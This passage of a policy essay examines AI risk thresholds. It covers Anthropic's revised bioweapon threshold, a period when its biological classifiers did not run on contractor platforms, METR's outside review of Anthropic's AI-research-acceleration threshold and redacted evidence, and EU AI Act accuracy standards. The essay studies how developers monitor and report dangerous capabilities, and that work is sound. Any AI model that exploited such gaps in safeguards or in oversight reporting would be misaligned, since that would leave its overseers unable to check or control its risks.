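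A company can also move the threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons, saying the new text would better track the threat that concerned it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and the new one covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said its models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. It would have struggled to say that its models did not meet the old one. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new definition leaves out every other way a model could help.

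The change may still be an improvement, because "significantly help" is hard to test and a good search engine could meet that standard. Anthropic also had little to gain financially, since its plan for novel weapons mainly extended safeguards it already used. But a reader who sees only "not reached" in both February and August would not know that the question had changed in between.

### Companies as the main witnesses

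Few companies have published decisions of this kind, and most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's record shows why that evidence is weak. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms its contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A later search found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic had missed the gap when it wrote its February Risk Report, and in August it raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". People who had read that Opus 4 was under ASL-3 would have had no reason to suspect the gap.

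Outside checks have been limited. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a forum post on the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably did not reach the novel-weapons threshold, but finds that the decision relied on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of these risks for that model.

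### "Not ruled out" as a third answer

Tests can show that a model is above or below a threshold, or they can be inconclusive. A legal category usually allows only for above or below, so when the tests are inconclusive, somebody has to decide whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold.

When Anthropic announced the Opus 4 decision, TIME ran the headline *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which is accurate about the safeguards but suggests that the model had crossed a line. If an official records the model as having "reached" the threshold, the record will not show that the uplift result was below Anthropic's own limit or that the company called the decision provisional. A weak laboratory result nine months later then looks like proof of a false alarm, when it is only further uncertain evidence. Other developers might also hesitate to take precautions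 if doing so means having their model officially recorded as dangerous.

Recording it as "reached" can also make temporary restrictions permanent, and these restrictions have drawbacks. Classifiers that block dangerous biology research will sometimes block useful research too, because the two overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom.

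Recording the model as "not reached" is the more dangerous error, because it treats a failure to rule out a risk as evidence that the risk is absent. A rival with an equally capable model could cite the record to justify releasing it without safeguards, and nobody would have a duty to run the slower study that might settle the question. The difference between a risk that hasn't been ruled out and one that is absent matters more as models improve. In September 2026, the US broadcaster WDBO reported Anthropic's view that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that for current models the evidence is "no longer certain".

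A regulator could add "not ruled out" as a separate category. A developer whose model fell into it would apply the safeguards provisionally, report its estimate of the probability that the model is over the threshold, and state what result would change its mind and when it expects to have that result. Anthropic applied safeguards provisionally in May 2025 and said it would keep testing, but it gave no probability or date.

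## An outside review of Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Outsiders usually see a company's conclusion about a threshold but not the analysis behind it. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was able to compare the two for Anthropic's threshold on AI that speeds up AI research. It read the public version and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data.

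Anthropic treats such a speed-up as a danger because it would make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. The speed-up is also unusually hard to measure. A biology test gives each model a score, but measuring a rate of progress requires scores from many models over time, plus an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

### What counts as twice as fast

Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

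- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research (and not to more staff or computing power, for example), so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

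Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer at double the rate would make in one year. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

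Anthropic has changed the wording of this threshold several times. Its 2025 policy had one threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for a dramatic acceleration compared with average progress from 2018 to 2024. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked whether a model was close to fully automating the activities needed for research in key fields. The company had updated the threshold again by the time of its August *Risk Report* (2026).

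Some of these changes make the threshold harder to reach. Replacing a whole research staff is much harder than replacing one junior member, and the fastest sustained pace in a period is at least as high as the average. The words "or expect" make the threshold easier to reach, because a forecast is enough to meet it.

Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports.

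### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

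The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. This is probably the survey's worst flaw for a company trying to show that a risk is very low.

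Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results toward lower risk.

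One of the five never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer, which Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from an updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The wording of the survey may also have affected the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model required the next safety level, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge such things well. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

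Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic had ruled out full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without it. If models ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people chose the research directions, survey respondents could still answer "unlikely". Under the July wording, that speed-up would meet the threshold if it doubled the rate of progress.

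METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. That kind of evidence is not available for a model that a company uses only internally. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%", along with direct measures such as algorithmic efficiency over time.

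### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report covered models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one that Anthropic called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa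 reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But it left out the uncertainty, which mattered a great deal so close to the threshold. Suppose the best estimate had been 1.97, with errors in either direction equally likely. To be 90% sure the true figure was below 2, Anthropic would have needed a 95% interval from about 1.92 to 2.02, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2 or 3%.

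The missing sentence would not have helped a competitor either, because readers would have learned that the company may have exceeded a factor of 2, but not how.

The phrase "factor of 2" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the total acceleration or only to AI's share of it. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.8. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace, even though the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly and substantially due to AI.

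In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But the two organisations differed on whether those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR thinks it plausible that they had.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

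METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made the estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa, they did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

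Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is how fast scores have risen on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
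|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, alternative ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The interval alone would make the result look more certain than it is, because the analyst's decisions add more uncertainty than the scores do.

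One such decision is when the faster trend began, which can change the result substantially. In the figures Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026, progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6, the next model released. METR had several more months of data to work with.

It could also include models that Anthropic had never released, and date them from when most employees got access. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). With public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. An outside agency that tests only released models would therefore have trouble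 detecting this kind of acceleration.

The acceleration estimate depends as much on the baseline as on the recent pace. METR suggests that the figure may be lower, at 1.4, with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make any later increase look larger. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, so if that pace was 20% above METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6. But if AI was already contributing to research in 2025, the true baseline is lower and the acceleration is greater.

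METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors were probably important in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try far more ideas, while another said hiring was probably the largest factor.

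### Twelve times faster, and only twice as fast

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the estimate is consistent with an overall acceleration by a factor of 2. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted material.

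Her argument starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each normally brings a threefold gain in a year, and twice the usual progress would be an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. (Cotra uses a range of two to three.)

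Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

speed-up in algorithmic progress = √(speed-up in labour)

If the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of effective labour, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The easiest improvements also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the amount needed over time, so Cotra estimates roughly 10 times as much. She calls this estimate very uncertain, and the square-root relationship is a modelling assumption that nobody has measured at Anthropic.

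The calculation still shows why a regulator has to be careful with the word "acceleration". A company could describe the same situation as a tenfold speed-up of its researchers, a threefold speed-up of its algorithms or a twofold speed-up of its models. Anthropic's threshold uses only the last of these.

### Nearly even odds

METR attached no probability to its range of 1.3 to 3, so calculating the chance that the true acceleration exceeds 2 requires assumptions. One calculation assumes that METR was 90% sure the true figure was inside the range, and that errors are proportional, so that being too high by a factor of 1.5 is as likely as being too low by the same factor. The middle of the range is then the square root of 1.3 × 3, or about 1.97. The match with Anthropic's indicator is a coincidence. If the logarithm of the acceleration follows a bell curve, the chance that the true figure exceeds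 2 is about 48%.

Treating the range as a 95% interval also gives about 48%. An ordinary bell curve centred on 2.15 gives about 61%. On either assumption, "below 2" and "above 2" have roughly equal support, so reporting only one of them leaves out most of what METR found.

When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the choice of default matters more than the evidence. Under the earlier rule for weighing mistakes, a company that thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act if the chance that the threshold has been met is above 10%. Anthropic's private view in August was somewhat more sceptical than METR's, but "plausible" surely means more than 10%, so a company that applied the rule would have treated the threshold as met.

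Anthropic has two good replies to this. First, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so a miss in July may not have been nine times as bad as a false alarm. Second, a different baseline can reverse the result. If 1.4 is the right central estimate and the proportional uncertainty is the same, the chance of exceeding 2 falls to about 8%, just under the trigger.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the threshold is supposed to provide a warning before the danger arrives. Several of the planned protections, such as security against the best-resourced attackers, could take a long time to build. If research is accelerating, a delay of a few months also allows more progress than it used to.

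### What the redactions removed

METR chose its own methods and drew its own conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish about the evidence. The arrangements had changed over the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review of a different part of the August report, is a useful comparison.

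| METR's work | Private evidence | Anthropic's rights | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May review of research automation | A supplement and written answers | Redact or veto | None |
| October review of misalignment | The internal risk report only | Redact or veto | None |
| November assessment of acceleration | Internal data and interviews | Redact | Most of the key evidence |

The November terms were better for independence, because METR mentions a right to redact non-public information but no veto over publication. However, readers could check less of the work than before. A company is likely to consider more of an outside reviewer's evidence confidential when the reviewer has deeper access.

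METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The gap is particularly large on whether acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important finding in the assessment, but the public can't examine the bottleneck analysis behind it.

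Readers can still infer something about the private evidence from METR's overall figure of 2. The public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and one of the main alternatives gives only 1.4. If the private evidence had clearly supported the low end, METR would presumably have chosen a lower figure. But this inference depends on METR's competence and independence, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

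METR took no payment from Anthropic, although the company provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

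Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

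The safety reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a list of the most effective research methods could cause the acceleration that worries Anthropic. But the redactions also serve the company's commercial interest, and an outsider who can't see the material can't tell which reason applies to a given passage. A regulator that could read the full version in confidence would not have this problem. Mowshowitz considers the redactions acceptable if they are what it takes to get the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

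The public version could probably contain more without helping competitors. METR could report only whether each redacted indicator pointed above 2, below 2 or neither way. Readers would then know whether the redacted indicators nearly all agreed or were badly divided.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Cotra reports that in a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, she thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

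On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met without conceding that its August statement had been wrong.

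The filing counts in the company's favour because Anthropic accepted a classification that brings extra work and closer scrutiny. But a statement to investors is not a neutral measurement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, offered about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $56 billion to $63 billion in total. News that the company's research is speeding up is a warning to buyers about risk, but it also suggests that the company is ahead of its rivals.

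Recording only that Anthropic met the threshold in November leaves out whether this was a forecast or an observation. Readers might conclude that the pace of progress doubled between August and November, though the published evidence is also compatible with hardly any change.

The definition also counts expectations, but the policy gives no date by which the doubling has to arrive. Suppose a developer's acceleration is now 1.5 and rises by 0.1 a month. The developer can expect to reach 2 in five months, so it meets the threshold today if expectations about the next year count, but not if only those about the next quarter do. A regulator who adopted this kind of threshold would have to set that period in advance, along with the baseline and how probable the doubling must be for an expectation to count.

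## Technical standards and acceptable accuracy for high-risk systems

The thresholds discussed so far concern models that may be too capable. The EU AI Act also regulates systems that may not work well enough, such as software that marks exams or reads medical scans. Providers of these systems want to score above the threshold, and the harm comes from the cases the system gets wrong.

### Article 15

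An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and public services. The product category covers AI in goods that already need an outside assessment before sale, such as MRI scanners. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed this category by excluding components that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

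Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but the Act does not say what level is appropriate. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of answers a system gets right, but the Commission uses the word more broadly, for how well a system does the job it was designed for. Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs vary or something goes wrong.

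EU product laws usually state the required result and leave the technical detail to a harmonised standard. An inspector can't check whether accuracy is "appropriate", but can check whether a provider selected, measured and validated its metrics as a standard describes. Providers may show compliance without following the standard. Those who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 15, but remain responsible for meeting it.

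Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result to accept. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles.

### Which mistakes count

One skin cancer app claimed "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program could reach a similar figure by telling everyone they are healthy. (The press headline referred to accuracy in ruling out cancer, which is a narrower claim, and the percentage alone does not reveal the difference.)

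Suppose 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, and a hospital is choosing between two detectors. Recall is the share of melanomas that a detector finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 18 of 20 | 400 | 96.0% | 90% | 4% |
| Detector B | 10 of 20 | 40 | 99.5% | 50% | 20% |
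| Always "healthy" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none |

The useless program has the highest accuracy and Detector A the lowest, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment as equally bad. A developer could correct this by counting each miss as several false alarms. Detector A finds eight more melanomas than Detector B but also raises 360 more false alarms, so A is the better choice if a miss is worse than 45 false alarms.

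Doctors, patients and the people who pay for appointments may disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case. Some ethicists would reject the question, because it assumes that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service. But a hospital that picks a detector by its accuracy is already treating a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

The Act requires providers to document and justify their metrics. It doesn't prescribe any metric or specify what a justification should include, so a provider could defend either detector in its documentation.

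### Combining metrics

A provider who cares about both recall and precision may want to combine them into one number. The usual choice is the F-score, a kind of average that is low if either one is low. On its standard version, Detector B scores 0.29 and Detector A scores 0.08.

Raising a setting called β makes recall count more. In this example, A overtakes B only when β is above about 4.5. That value corresponds to 45 false alarms per missed cancer, which few people would guess, and it would correspond to a different number with different detectors. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the effect of β is not linear, which makes it hard for an auditor to infer the priorities behind a score. A weighted sum is easier to interpret, at least when it has only a few parts.

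They favour reporting the metrics separately. This is good advice for the same reason it was for the four benchmark scores in the proposed capability threshold, and it requires no extra work. But it only postpones the judgement, because somebody must still decide how much recall and how much precision are enough.

### 95.3% overall

The choice of test data determines how much the software's errors on each group affect the result. Suppose a public agency requires 95% accuracy from software that checks benefit applications. It tests the software on 1,000 applicants, of whom 900 are native speakers of the official language and 100 are not.

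| Group | People | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 97% | 27 |
| Other applicants | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 95.3% | 47 |

The software passes even though one applicant in ten belongs to a group with a 20% error rate, nearly seven times the rate for other applicants. This group accounts for 43% of all errors.

Whether the software passes also depends on who took part. If the second group made up 30% of applicants, as it might in a large city, overall accuracy would be 91.9% and the same software would fail. It passes only if the group's share is below about 12%.

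A single overall figure also gives the developer a poor incentive. Raising accuracy by one point for the larger group improves the overall figure as much as raising it by nine points for the smaller group, and the one-point gain may well be easier to achieve.

The Act partly addresses this problem. A provider's technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used, so the 80% figure should be in the file. But the Act doesn't limit the size of the gap. An official who reads the file can object to the gap, but has no reason to open the file after seeing only "95.3%, passed".

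Providers also have to decide which groups to examine. A common method, stratified sampling, keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the training and test data. Doing this for several characteristics at once requires a very large dataset. Without one, a developer has to compromise, usually by matching each characteristic separately. The test data may then have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but hardly any Black women, and poor results for them could go unnoticed. Less obvious differences, such as which camera took the photograph, also matter. If a dataset has several pictures of each patient, the developer should probably keep all of a patient's pictures in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the test will partly measure how well the system recognises people it has already seen.

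Statistical uncertainty estimates don't solve this. The most common method, bootstrapping, draws many new test sets from the existing data and measures how much the score varies between them, so it can't show how the system treats people who were never in the data.

### A fixed test and a wider population

NIST, the US standards institute, has recently distinguished between two quantities that people call accuracy. One is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. The other, which NIST calls generalised accuracy, is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark could have been drawn. A score can be a precise estimate of the first but only a rough estimate of the second.

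Suppose that, for the earlier model that answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, half the questions are easy (a 90% chance of success) and half are hard (10%). The table shows the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Runs per question | Accuracy on these 100 questions | Accuracy on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 5.9 points | ± 9.8 points |
| 10 | ± 1.9 points | ± 8.1 points |

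As with GPQA-diamond, more runs help only up to a point, after which the test needs more questions.

NIST estimates both quantities with a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. It also assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve. Fitting it to many answers shows how much of the variation comes from the questions and how much from chance. The analysis of 22 frontier models mentioned at the start used this method.

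Much high-risk software, such as a conventional medical image classifier, always gives the same output for the same input, so its accuracy on a fixed test has no random error. The classifier's accuracy on next year's patients is still uncertain, and Article 15 should be about that figure. A provider can truthfully report the test accuracy with no margin of error, but a standard ought to require an estimate of accuracy on future patients.

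NIST's guidance sets no pass mark. Its method assumes that the test is a fair sample of the wider population. This assumption is doubtful for a benchmark of hand-picked questions, but more realistic for a melanoma detector, because a hospital can define its patient population and sample from it.

### How good is good enough

A natural acceptance level is the performance of the people who do the job now, but some perform better than others. A provider could compare its system with the average dermatologist or the best one, on one metric or on all of them.

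The right comparison also depends on how the system will be used. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a family doctor noticing a suspicious mole. Software that replaces the dermatologist should do better than the dermatologist, but software that only adds a check at the family doctor's could be less accurate than a dermatologist and still help. One could also argue for a stricter standard where patients find it harder to contest a program's decision than a doctor's. An entirely new procedure has nothing to be compared with, so the decision has to depend on how much harm people are prepared to accept.

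Whoever sets the level must also decide whether it applies to each group and how to account for chance. In the benefits example, the agency could require 95% for both groups. But a group whose true accuracy is exactly 95% would score lower in about 38% of tests with 100 people. If the agency instead wanted to be 95% sure that the true accuracy was above the required level, the software would have to get at least 99 of the 100 right, and software with a true accuracy of 97% would do that only about one time in five. If an agency sets a level for each group without setting sample sizes, the results will depend mostly on chance. The solution is to test more people from the smaller group than its share of the population would suggest.

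### European standards at the end of 2026

A standard could settle some of these matters. In January 2026, the European committees CEN and CENELEC were still drafting prEN 18229-2, the standard that should cover accuracy and robustness. It is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to set procedures and leave accuracy thresholds to providers and, ultimately, the authorities. European standards bodies tend to avoid hard moral questions, the uses listed in Annex III have little in common, and experts within many fields disagree about tolerable error rates. Existing international standards for software testing and machine learning are also mostly procedural. Technical reports on computer vision and language tasks are in preparation, but the researchers doubt that these will settle such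 questions either. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage the development of accuracy benchmarks, but when the paper was written, it was unclear whether anyone was developing them.

According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. That step gives a standard its legal effect. But EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, and doesn't show how many melanomas a product misses. Providers still had no harmonised standard they could rely on to show that their products' accuracy was appropriate.

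The delay has already changed the law. The Omnibus postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute a compliance burden that was "heavier than expected" to the late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up authorities and assessment procedures.

The postponement effectively exempts some systems. A system on the market before the duties apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company starts selling a marking tool to private schools in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the tool need not meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

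The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the accuracy standard is late again. Each provider would then have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in the 27 countries may disagree with its decision.

Two recent initiatives have somewhat different aims. The Commission has proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports. In November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the work on AI standards more transparent, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Consulting more people usually takes longer, but publishing drafts and the names of those who write them doesn't have to.

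### When an evaluation passes for a standard

*AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) also addresses who writes the rules. It uses "standard" in the engineering sense, for a way of doing something technical that experts have agreed on and a recognised body has approved. Abdu and Jacobs argue that other industries first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it, while in AI the evaluations come first, and companies and governments talk about them as if a standard had already been agreed.

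An evaluation that borrows the status of a technical standard seems neutral because standards seem neutral, and it seems to measure safety or fairness because experts produced it. People also assume that it works equally well for everyone. With this borrowed status, a company that publishes a test for child safety or election misinformation begins to look like an authority on those subjects, and influence moves from regulators, and from specialists in civil rights or consumer protection, to people who know how to build AI.

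In the benefits example, a developer could publish a "fairness standard" of 95% overall accuracy. The figure would be calculated correctly, but averaging the two groups together would be a political decision made without anyone from the smaller group. The developer could also have picked a test its software passes, since many tests exist and no one has agreed which to use.

Abdu and Jacobs rely on examples of how people talk about evaluation. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and made evaluations one of its central tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, calls benchmarks "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". These examples show that such language is common, but not how often it has changed a decision. Some can also be read more charitably. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,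 told the US Senate that AI testing was far less developed than testing for cars and aeroplanes, Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. But his comparison was accurate, and he was also asking for funding for measurement so that rigorous standards would mean something.

Their criticism applies less directly to CEN and CENELEC, which have formal procedures for reaching agreement. But Abdu and Jacobs concede that real standards also have a mixed history. Large firms have steered committees through funding and membership, and have promoted complicated standards that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. The Ombudsman's request suggests that an official procedure doesn't remove concerns about who takes part.

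They want people affected by a system and experts in the harms concerned to help reach agreement on the goals before the tests are set. They don't conclude that regulators should do without standards.

The practical case for common standards is strong, particularly under this law, which lets most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Without a shared method, each provider can choose the metric, data and acceptance level that suit its product, and an inspector who wants to compare two products has to redo the tests. A small company would also have to pay lawyers and statisticians to develop a procedure, duplicating work its competitors are doing. For some products, the manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment only by following harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Without them, it has to pay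 for that assessment. A procedural standard that required providers to report results for each group, with sample sizes and margins of error, would still let them choose the acceptance level, but it would make a bad choice much harder to hide.

### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to go further and set numerical limits on the probability of failure. Aviation already does this for safety-critical functions such as flight control, where the accepted probability of failure is at most one in a billion per hour. They argue that society accepts a certain number of deaths when it sets a speed limit, and that it would be more honest to make the same decision openly for AI.

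In this scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, written δ, and the range of conditions the system must cope with, such as glare on a camera lens. The developer then has to show that the true failure rate is no higher than δ. Because the authority has already made the value judgement in public, only a factual question is left for testing.

The test, called RoMA, starts with an input that the system classifies correctly. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of it and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these figures follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, the tester can calculate how often a wrong answer would reach a set level of confidence, even if none did in the sample. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin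 of error. The system gets a certificate only if the resulting upper limit is at or below δ. The tester doesn't need access to the model's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test.

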